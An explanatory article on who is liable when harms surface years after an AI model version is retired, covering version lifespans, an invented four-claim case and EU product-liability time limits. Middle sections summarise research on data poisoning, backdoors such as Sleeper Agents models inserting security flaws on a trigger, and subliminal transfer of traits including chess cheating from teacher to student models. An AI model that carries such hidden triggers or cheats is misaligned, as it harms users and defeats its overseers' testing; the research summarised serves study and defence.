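# Who answers for harms that surface years after an AI model version is retired

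## How a harm can outlast the model version that caused it

AI companies usually withdraw a model version within two years, but some of the harm it causes takes far longer to appear. If a model recommends a dose that is slightly too high, the drug can damage a patient's kidneys over a decade. A flaw planted in a model can stay inactive until a particular input triggers it. By the time the injured person looks for someone to hold responsible, customers can no longer use the version, its maker may have closed, and other firms may have built its weights into their own products. Courts have dealt with delayed harm from medicines and asbestos, but AI versions leave the market much sooner, and most buyers never had a copy.

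The harm usually involves two kinds of organisation. The *provider* is the company that develops a model and offers it to others. The *deployer* uses the model in its own product or decisions, for example a hospital that builds it into prescribing software.

### Weights, versions and services

Training produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A *model version* is one fixed set of weights released under its own identifier. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how fast versions lose their commercial value and attributed the loss to obsolescence, since weights do not wear out. Newer versions from rival firms take about four fifths of the revenue share that a version loses, and the developer's own newer versions take a smaller part. Because a version's weights do not change, a defect present in them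 at release is still in every exact copy ten years later.

A product name often doesn't identify the model version behind it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which covers a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one unchanging model. All nine providers in the study offered dated or numbered identifiers, but only two published a central list of the snapshot behind each family name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several different models since May 2024. Providers can also change the standing instructions, safety filters or routing around a model without changing its public name. A patient who remembers years later which app gave the advice, and even which model family it used, may still not know the version.

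Providers offer versions in two main ways. A *hosted* model runs on computers that the provider or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests over the internet without ever holding the weights. A *downloadable* model, often called open-weight, is a set of files that others can copy and run. A provider can also license the weights privately to one firm, which then has its own copy.

Whether a model is hosted or downloadable determines whether the provider can later take it away. A programmer can keep an old software library for as long as it runs, but Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires* that nobody can do the same with a hosted model, because requests to it fail from the shutdown date. For downloadable models, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, recorded no retirement date. Copies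 of these models keep working even if the developer loses interest in them.

### Deprecation, retirement and deletion

*Deprecation* is a provider's announcement that it will withdraw a version, which still works in the meantime. *Retirement* is the date when the version stops being available on a given service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.5 as deprecated on 23 November 2026, with retirement set for 22 January 2027. That is the sixty days' notice Anthropic promises for publicly released models. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown" and normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it may give only two weeks for a preview model.

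*Deletion* goes further than retirement, because the provider destroys every copy of the weights it holds. People easily confuse the two, partly because of the vocabulary. Google Cloud's *model versions*, for instance, describes retired versions as permanently deactivated, but this only means that requests return an error. OpenAI sometimes lets developers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so the weights of those models must still exist. Anthropic has promised to preserve its weights for the long term. A claimant can therefore learn from a retirement date when customers lost access, but not whether the weights still exist.

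After a model is retired, people still use the advice they took from it and the documents they saved. They may also keep using a *derived model*, which is a model made from another model's weights or trained on its outputs. The usual way to make one is *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose. A model that a customer fine-tunes on OpenAI's platform shuts down on the same schedule as the model it was based on. But a firm that holds its own copy of the weights can keep running its derived model for years after the original is retired.

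### How long versions last

Jameel Ahmed Siddiqui compiled a census of 22 model version retirements at three providers in 2026. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) recomputed its figures from the underlying file in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months and the mean was 18.7, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months. Seventeen of the 22 versions lasted under 24 months.

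The sample is small, and Ku and Siddiqui do not present it as a full list. Its release dates come from Siddiqui's earlier publication and may differ from the first day customers could use a version on a particular service. It also includes a planned date, 16 October 2026 for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which Google later changed to 20 October. Any list of retirements also leaves out versions still running, and leaving out enough long-lived ones would make the typical lifespan look too short. For example, OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and will shut it down in January 2027, after about thirty months.

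The providers' own dates nevertheless lead to much the same answer. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) collects release and retirement dates from the official pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its table has thirteen Anthropic entries, one of which covers the whole first generation of Claude, and Anthropic has now retired all thirteen. The median time from release to retirement is 16.3 months. Only Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Haiku lasted more than 24 months, and neither by much. Anthropic's most recent retirements came sooner, with Claude Opus 4.1 retired after twelve months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about fourteen, in November 2026.

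OpenAI's model lifetimes vary more. The company withdrew GPT-4.5 Preview after four and a half months, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a scheduled life of 40.3 months, which matches the longest interval in Siddiqui's census.

Zhang and colleagues studied 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral. To account for versions still in service, they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that counts each of these as having lasted at least as long as it has so far. The median lifespan was again 16 months. It was 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google. The sample overlaps with the census, so it does not independently confirm the result, but versions still in service do not seem to have distorted the median much. It is safe to say that hosted versions from these companies usually last under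 two years, though this does not apply to downloadable models.

Providers have an ordinary commercial reason to retire models at this pace. Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a version typically had about one percent of its peak revenue share when it was shut down.

Models are sometimes retired before the medical papers that used them are published. Wolfrath and colleagues examined 8,931 mentions of particular models in biomedical papers and found that in 42% of them, the model was retired before publication or within two years after it. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Dong and colleagues found that computational linguistics papers gave an exact snapshot in only 14% of their mentions of closed models. If researchers, who are supposed to record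 their instruments, lose track of versions this quickly, a patient has little chance of remembering a decade later which version was involved.

Deployers may not make the change visible either. Kim traced how open-source projects responded when a provider retired the model they relied on, and estimated that 82% of the moves to another model came after the shutdown date. The typical change was a new model name in a couple of files, and only 8% of the projects that named their new model had switched provider. Hospitals and banks may well be more careful than the projects Kim could see on GitHub. Still, a product can keep its name and screen layout while the model inside it changes, and its users may have no reason to notice.

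### One version, several retirement dates

A version can also have more than one retirement date, because cloud companies that resell a model may set their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services on 19 February 2026. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists 11 May as the shutdown date on Google Cloud, and AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* instructs customers of Amazon's Bedrock service to leave the model before 28 April. Other versions have wider gaps between dates, some of which come from AWS's *model lifecycle*.

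| Version | End on Anthropic's services | End on another service | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | Google Cloud, 1 August 2025 | 5 months earlier |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | Amazon Bedrock, 30 July 2026 | 12 months later |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | Google Cloud, 11 May 2026 | almost 3 months later |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Google Cloud, 23 August 2026 | 4 months later |
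| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Amazon Bedrock, 10 September 2026 | almost 5 months later |

A model version can retire on different dates on different services, which matters in a dispute. Somebody who used Claude Sonnet 3.7 through Google Cloud in April 2026 was using a version that Anthropic's page lists as retired in February. A defendant who looked only at that page might wrongly conclude that the claimant had the wrong model. Ku and Siddiqui therefore argue that a record should name the service and the time of use along with the version. Announced dates can also change. Google postponed the retirement of one of its image models from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, so an old announcement is weak evidence of when a service stopped.

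### An invented case with four claims

Late claims face two legal time limits. A *limitation period* is the time allowed for suing, and it often starts when the injured person knew or should have known of the harm. An *expiry period*, which US law calls a statute of repose, sets an absolute deadline counted from the product's release, regardless of what the injured person knew.

In a hypothetical case, a provider places a model version, V1, on the EU market as a hosted service on 1 March 2027 and licenses the weights to a second firm. The second firm fine-tunes them into V2, which it releases on 1 June 2028. The provider retires V1 on 15 July 2028, after sixteen and a half months on the market, which is close to the median life of a real version.

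| Date | Event | Time since V1's release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The provider releases V1 | |
| 2028, before the retirement | A patient follows V1's dosing advice (Claim A) | about 1 year |
| 1 June 2028 | The second firm releases V2 | 15 months |
| 15 July 2028 | The provider retires V1 | 16.5 months |
| 2030 | Another patient's injury shows (Claim B) | about 3 years |
| 2033 | A company loses money (Claim D) | about 6 years |
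| April 2038 | V2 destroys a family's files (Claim C) | 11 years |
| 2038 | The V1 defect behind Claim B comes to light | about 11 years |
| 2039 | The first patient's kidney injury shows (Claim A) | about 12 years |

In **Claim A**, the injury itself appears late. The patient follows V1's dosing advice in 2028 but has no visible symptoms until 2039, when slow kidney damage shows. The patient therefore has nothing to sue over while V1 is still easy to examine.

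In **Claim B**, the patient is visibly ill in 2030, only two years after V1's retirement, but nobody discovers the defect in V1 that caused the illness until 2038. For those eight years, the patient knows about the harm but has no particular reason to connect it with an AI model.

**Claim C** concerns a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. V1's weights contained one, and it survived the second firm's fine-tuning. In April 2038 that input appears and V2 destroys the files of a family that may never have heard of V1. The loss comes eleven years and one month after V1's release, but nine years and ten months after V2's. A ten-year cut-off, for example, would bar the family's claim if it ran from V1's release but allow it if it ran from V2's.

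In **Claim D**, V1 wrote a working procedure for a company while the service was running, and the company kept the document. In 2033, about five years after V1's retirement, the company's staff follow the procedure and the company suffers a purely financial loss. No derived model is involved.

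## Three ways a harm stays hidden for years

In the invented case, V1's faults can persist after its retirement in the documents it wrote and in V2, which inherited its backdoor. Faults in either place can go unnoticed for years, but the evidence they leave differs considerably. The quality of the research also differs. Several teams have measured faulty AI output staying in use, while most of what is known about inherited faults and backdoors comes from experiments on fairly small models.

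### Bad advice that people keep using

Suppose in Claim D an employee asks V1 how to restore the company's accounts after a system failure, and V1 gets one step wrong. A manager approves the document containing V1's answer, new staff learn from it, and someone copies the main steps into the handbook without mentioning V1. The company has no serious failure until 2033, so for five years nobody carries out the wrong step. People usually check a procedure when they adopt it and trust it afterwards. V1's retirement gives them no reason to check again, since nothing in the document stops working.

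Advice can become part of medical records in the same way. If a doctor enters the dose V1 recommended in a patient's file, the next doctor may renew the prescription without asking where the dose came from.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) defines "AI debris" as the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that go on influencing decisions after people stop using it. Frimpong sorts it into six types, two of which closely fit Claim D and the patient's file. *Procedural debris* is a way of working still based on the system's outputs. *Data debris* is the system's scores and classifications that remain in an organisation's records as if they were facts. The other four types cover lost skills, responsibility that nobody has accepted, damaged trust, and injuries that nobody has put right.

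Frimpong attributes the persistence partly to habit and partly to fear of blame. Staff come to treat the system's categories as good practice and lose the ability to do the task without the system. Managers who look closely at a failed system may produce evidence against themselves. Frimpong proposes a decommissioning checklist, but concedes that few organisations would adopt it unless a regulator or a large customer made them.

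Frimpong illustrates the idea with two cases, only one of which is well documented. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning system to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The system treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many of them had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services took children from their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to government reports from that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

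The Dutch case is solid evidence that harm can outlast a system's withdrawal. It is weaker evidence that harm can stay hidden, because a family knows at once when the tax office demands its money back. But the families could not easily see how the software had picked them out, just as the patient in Claim B knows about the illness but not its cause.

The other case is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, developed between 2014 and 2017, which gave job applicants one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of past hiring, mostly of men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project after failing to remove the bias reliably. Frimpong finds it plausible that recruiters who had seen the scores went on judging CVs in the same way, but says this is an inference. Nobody carried out an independent audit, and Amazon has published no review of its later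 hiring.

#### Faulty code and invented references

Neither case shows how long a faulty output stays in use, but this is easier to study in program code because software projects usually keep a dated history of every change. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 changes that five AI coding assistants had made to 6,299 public projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change to identify the problems it introduced, then looked for those problems in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there, as were 22.8% of those more than nine months old.

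Most of these problems would never hurt anyone. About 89% of the problems the assistants introduced were untidy code that is hard to maintain. Another 6% could make a program fail, and just under 5% were possible security weaknesses. The checkers also make mistakes. When Liu and colleagues inspected a sample by hand, they confirmed about 86% of the problems as real. They tracked only AI-written changes, so we can't tell from their figures whether human mistakes last just as long.

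Nine months is shorter than the life of a typical model version, so the study does not show faults outliving the version that wrote them. But it gives little sign that old problems disappear by themselves. Of the problems under three months old, 21.3% had survived, a slightly lower share than in the oldest group, although the study compared different batches of code rather than following one batch over time. In one project, a change from December 2024 made the program contact another computer without setting a time limit, which could leave it waiting forever. The fault was still in the project's latest version when Liu and colleagues checked.

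Code is also easier to trace than most advice. Liu and colleagues identified the AI-written changes from author names, email addresses and similar marks in each project's history. But they grouped all versions of each tool under one name, so their data can link a fault to Claude or Copilot but not to a model version.

For text, the best-measured error is the invented citation, a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers against publication databases. Some references had always failed to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the study counted only failures above the rate from before chatbots. It estimated that the four collections it covered would gain 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

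Editors and reviewers removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) to their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints were still there. Some invented papers now have their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so an author who looks one up may take the entry as confirmation that the paper exists.

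A separate audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected. The audit could not establish that AI had caused the fabrications. Practical Neurology reports that Topaz's team also considered deliberate misconduct and "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes. The team did not measure how many fabricated references its method missed.

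An invented reference can eventually do harm if someone bases medical advice on it. In HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz warns that people who write clinical guidelines cannot tell that the evidence they rely on does not exist. In one audited paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Yet fabricated citations are about the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. Zhao and colleagues expect similar errors to be more common and harder to find in clinical notes and company documents, which have no comparable index. An example would be a slightly wrong dose in a patient's file.

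#### When the model is no longer there to ask

A reader who suspects a piece of AI-written text could put the same question to the same model, but only while that model is available. In a biomedical study, Wolfrath and colleagues searched 61,077 abstracts and found 5,242 papers that had used one of the 50 most common models. Early retirement affected 42% of the mentions, as the previous section noted, but only 2.9% involved a model already retired when the paper was published. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, so a typical reader has about a year and a half to repeat the work.

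Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts and used another AI model to extract the names, though it did well when two people checked a sample of fifty. They also measured something narrower than harm, since a paper can still be correct after its model is gone, even though readers have lost one way to check it.

The people most likely to notice bad advice are those who use it and know what the result should look like. A pharmacist may question a dose, or a new employee may ask why the handbook requires an odd step. They will usually have the document and its date. A saved conversation with the model would be much better evidence, but few people keep one for ten years.

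### Faults that pass into other models

In Claim C the second firm inherits V1's backdoor by copying its weights, but a firm can also inherit a fault without ever holding the weights. Developers often make smaller or cheaper models through distillation, which means training one model, the *student*, on text produced by another, the *teacher*. If the teacher has a fault, the student may pick it up.

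Such a fault is hard to find because each firm sees only its own part of the chain. The student model's developer tests it for its intended job. The student's users may never have heard of the teacher model, and the teacher's provider has little reason to follow complaints about other companies' products after retiring the teacher.

#### How little poisoned data it takes

Outsiders may have caused the fault in the first model in the chain. *Data poisoning* means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where strangers can write and edit pages. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

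Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The planted behaviour appeared at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

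Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The behaviours tested were simple, though, such as producing nonsense after a particular phrase in the main experiment, and 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. The researchers left open whether a more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

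This matters for late claims because a provider could release V1 without knowing that a few hundred documents had corrupted it. Two providers that collected the same web pages could even have the same fault in otherwise unrelated models.

#### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering the text a teacher model produces can fail to keep the teacher's faults out of a student model trained on that text. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from an ordinary model. The owl-loving teacher's student still acquired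 the preference. They call this effect *subliminal learning*, and they also found it with code and written reasoning.

The paper gives a mathematical explanation for the case in which teacher and student start from the same weights. In that case, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. The content of the data therefore matters less than one would expect.

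One later attempt to repeat the work ran into the problem this reference describes. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, could not rerun the main experiment because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the GPT-4 models it used. They tested three downloadable models instead. In Alibaba's Qwen, the effect could be very large. A student whose teacher favoured one politician named that politician in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. For a few animals, students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

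Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor who read the training data years later would probably see nothing wrong with it.

A liking for owls is harmless, so it matters whether worse traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student saw only numbers in training, but it answered 23.5% of such questions in French and none of those with a man's name. It had therefore learned both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it, as in a backdoor. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before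 training.

In all of these experiments, the student learned less than the teacher had, and both came from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer is possible, but they did not try to find out how often it happens.

#### When the transfer fails

The choice of base model matters most. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tested preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo, an American research model, and found no transfer in either direction (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). But a preference may sometimes pass between base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a student based on Meta's Llama that was trained on a million number sequences written by a cat-loving Qwen model. It named the cat in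 a few percent of its answers, whereas a Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57 to 80%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in much smaller models. In training runs where the student showed the trait more strongly than every comparison student, the median gain was about 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 points when they came from two different model families. Far fewer runs between families showed any gain. But earlier papers it cites did find transfer between families when the teacher wrote ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Commercial distillation mostly uses ordinary text, so a different base model seems to lower the risk without removing it.

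The training method matters too. Many firms fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, saw the effect with full training as well, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Until someone settles this for larger models, full training is not a dependable safeguard.

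Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could disappear when they changed the standing instructions that accompany every question. With the same instructions in training and testing, one Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers. Without them, the figure was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A developer could therefore test a model under the wrong conditions and approve it without detecting the trait.

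Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through a longer chain of models. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, and then trained each new student on the previous student's numbers, for ten generations. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did so in 300 attempts. If a firm replaced its model every sixteen months, ten generations would take more than thirteen years.

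When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Yet its internal activity still shifted in the teacher's direction on every question. The researchers then added the difference between this student and the original model to the original model's activity, and mentions of owls returned. So the trait was still present in a model that appeared to have lost it. The experiment was narrow. It used one harmless trait and one small model, and the researchers had picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable data. Every generation also started from a fresh copy of the same base model, which favours transfer.

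The student's developer has the best chance of noticing an inherited fault, especially if it can compare the student with its teacher. Outside researchers can do the same when the weights are public. An investigator could trace the fault through the student's weights, the training files and any licence or invoice that shows where they came from. Without such documents, the investigator would need a technical test of whether the student derives from the teacher.

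### Backdoors that nobody has triggered yet

A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, the input that sets it off. V2 gives normal answers to everybody until April 2038 because nobody happens to use the trigger before then. The faulty procedure in Claim D, by contrast, was wrong from the start, and a careful reader could have spotted the mistake in 2028.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors. Testers measure how a model performs on typical inputs, where a model with a backdoor does as well as any other. In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that closely resembled the trigger, and the models nearly always behaved normally, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would need a great deal of luck to find the backdoor.

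#### Whether further training removes them

An unchanged copy of V1 keeps its backdoor, but the second firm's fine-tuning might have removed it from V2. How likely is that?

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger worked almost every time at first, but slowly became less reliable as they continued training the model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, a little over 1% of the length of its original training. The rate of decline depended on how the model had encountered the poisoned data. The researchers had only three such comparisons, so they did not try to derive a rule. They suggest that enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors.

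They did not test the training that commercial developers use to make a model helpful and safe, and they call earlier findings on it inconclusive. The best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, used models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers added these backdoors after the main training, so the result may not apply to backdoors planted through documents that an attacker leaves on the web.

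Claim C is therefore possible, but nobody can reliably estimate its probability. A backdoor has less opportunity to fade during a short fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, like the one that produced V2, than during long retraining. The experiments also measure persistence in training steps, which is of little use to a court that needs to know how many years a backdoor can last, because a derived model that its owner stops training in 2028 will be unchanged in 2038.

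#### What testing can and cannot find

Better tests might help, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a theoretical limit on what they can find. A dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer can plant a backdoor in it. If the customer can only send inputs and read the answers, no practical amount of testing will find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from an honest one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

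Goldwasser and colleagues proved less for a customer who also has the weights. That result covers two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features and one with a single layer of random units, but not large language models. It also needs stronger assumptions, namely that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are too hard to solve in practice.

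These proofs show that a skilled and dishonest developer could hide a backdoor extremely well. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and one planted through a few hundred poisoned web pages might be much easier to find. They also concern testing before anyone knows the trigger. Once the family's files have gone, an investigator who has the exact input can feed it to a copy of V2 and see what happens.

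Measurements of a model's internal activity may reveal more than its answers do. Vo and colleagues' method detected the owl preference even when the student never mentioned owls. But they had built the method by comparing the original model with teachers they knew preferred owls. When they used measurements that did not draw on the teachers, they could no longer tell the owl preference from a decoy. They studied an inherited preference, not a deliberate backdoor, but an investigator in Claim C would face a similar difficulty. It helps to know what to look for and to have V1 for comparison, but the provider may have deleted V1.

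Researchers planted every backdoor described here in their own models. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone discovering a backdoor in a commercial language model after the model was retired. This is only weak reassurance, because commercial language models are recent and a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no incident to report.

The family in Claim C would probably first suspect a virus or a mistake of their own. To connect the loss with V2, they would need a *log*, an automatic record of a model's inputs, outputs and settings. The deployer is most likely to have one and might notice the strange command in it. A security researcher could also find the backdoor before it does any damage, and whoever planted it already knows about it.

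| | Bad advice in use | Inherited fault | Untriggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains after retirement | Documents, records, code and habits | Models made from the version's weights or outputs | Hidden behaviour in surviving copies and derived models |
| Why discovery is slow | People stop checking advice once they have adopted it | The training data can look clean, and users may not know where the model came from | The model behaves normally until the trigger appears |
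| Trace | The document or code and its date; sometimes the name of the tool | The derived model's weights, training files and licence | The weights, and the triggering input if a log recorded it |
| Who could notice | Staff, pharmacists, programmers and auditors | The derived model's developer, or researchers who can compare it with the original | The person who meets the trigger, the deployer or a security researcher |
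| Evidence so far | Measurements of code and citations in real use; one documented public scandal | Experiments, mostly on small models | Experiments and mathematical proofs; apparently no confirmed case after retirement |
| Invented case | Claim D, and Claim A if the dose enters a medical record | Claim C | Claim C |

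## Checking whether a claim is still in time

By the time someone traces an injury to a retired model, they may have lost the right to sue. A lawyer would check which law applies, when the injured person knew enough for the limitation period to start, when the expiry period ends, and whether anything has paused or restarted either period. A claim can fail because the expiry period has ended, even if the limitation period is still running.

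### Which law applies

Under an EU regulation known as Rome II, EU courts usually apply to product claims the law of the country where the injured person lived when the damage occurred, provided the product was on sale there. That country's law also sets the time limits.

Those limits are much the same across the EU because national laws must follow a common directive. The new directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took every care, and it expressly includes software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May 2026.

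V1 reaches the market in March 2027, so it comes under the new directive. Model versions released before 9 December 2026 do not, even if they injure someone in 2035. Their victims are worse off because the old directive has no extension for injuries that are slow to appear, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software at all.

A directive does not usually bind private companies until governments turn it into national law, which they must do here by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its implementing law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law applies to apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December.

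Austria is late in passing its new law. The justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and the consultation ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill by 4 December. If the law took effect only after V1's release and did not apply retroactively, an Austrian patient with Claim A would face the old ten-year limit and might have to seek compensation from the Austrian state for the delay instead. The draft covers products released after 8 December 2026, so Austria could avoid this problem by keeping that date when it passes the law.

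The kind of loss also determines which law applies. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Claim D is excluded because the claimant is a company and its loss is purely financial. The company has to rely on its contract with the provider or on ordinary negligence law, each with its own national time limits. In Germany the standard period is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant knew, or should obviously have known, the facts. If the company understood in 2033 what had gone wrong, it would have until 31 December 2036, unless its contract set a shorter period.

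### When the three years start

The directive's three-year limitation period starts on the day the injured person knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. In Claim A, the symptoms in 2039 reveal only the damage, so the period does not start then. If in June 2041 a doctor connects the kidney damage with V1's dosing advice, and the hospital's records name the provider, the patient has until June 2044 to sue.

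The words "should reasonably have known" can make the three-year period start earlier. If a health authority had written to every patient of that hospital in 2040 to warn them about V1, the provider would argue that the three years began with the letter, whether or not the patient opened it.

Injuries that slowly get worse are another difficulty, because the patient may want to see how bad the damage becomes before suing. In a vaccine case, a French court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the three years could start only when such an injury had stabilised. EU Law Analysis (2025) summarises this question and a second one about the ten-year limit.

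The Court ruled in March 2026 that claimants can't wait for the injury to stabilise. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* explains that the period starts once the damage has definitively appeared and the claimant can link it to the product, even if the claimant doesn't yet know its full extent. The ruling concerned the 1985 directive, but courts will probably apply it to the new directive too, because the three conditions are nearly the same. So the patient in Claim A should not wait to find out whether the damage will lead to dialysis.

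National law decides what can pause or restart the three-year period. The German federal government's bill for the new law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), refers this question to the civil code, under which settlement talks pause the period. Talks do not pause the ten-year expiry period, so it is safer to sue before negotiating, because a claimant who spends the last year of that period in talks with the provider's insurer can end up with nothing.

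### The ten-year cut-off and the exception for slow injuries

Under the directive, the expiry period is normally ten years from the day the product reached the market, and a claimant who hasn't started legal proceedings by then loses the right to compensation. According to the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its rules, it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable for ever because products age and safety standards rise.

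The new directive makes one exception to its ten-year limit. Somebody who could not sue in that time because of "the latency of a personal injury" has 25 years. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says this covers symptoms that medical evidence shows are slow to emerge.

The exception is meant for cases like Claim A. V1 reached the market on 1 March 2027, so the ordinary period ended on 1 March 2037, about two years before the first symptom. The exception keeps the claim open until 1 March 2052, as long as the patient sues within three years of learning the necessary facts. If the provider had released V1 three months earlier, on 1 December 2026, the old directive would have ended the claim on 1 December 2036.

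The provider would probably look for earlier signs of illness. If a routine blood test in 2035 had shown failing kidneys, the provider could argue that latency had not stopped the patient from suing in time. The case would be borderline if the first symptom appeared in January 2037, leaving the patient only weeks to find the cause, identify the provider and file a claim. The directive guarantees no minimum time after symptoms appear, so a court would have to decide whether having only weeks made suing impossible.

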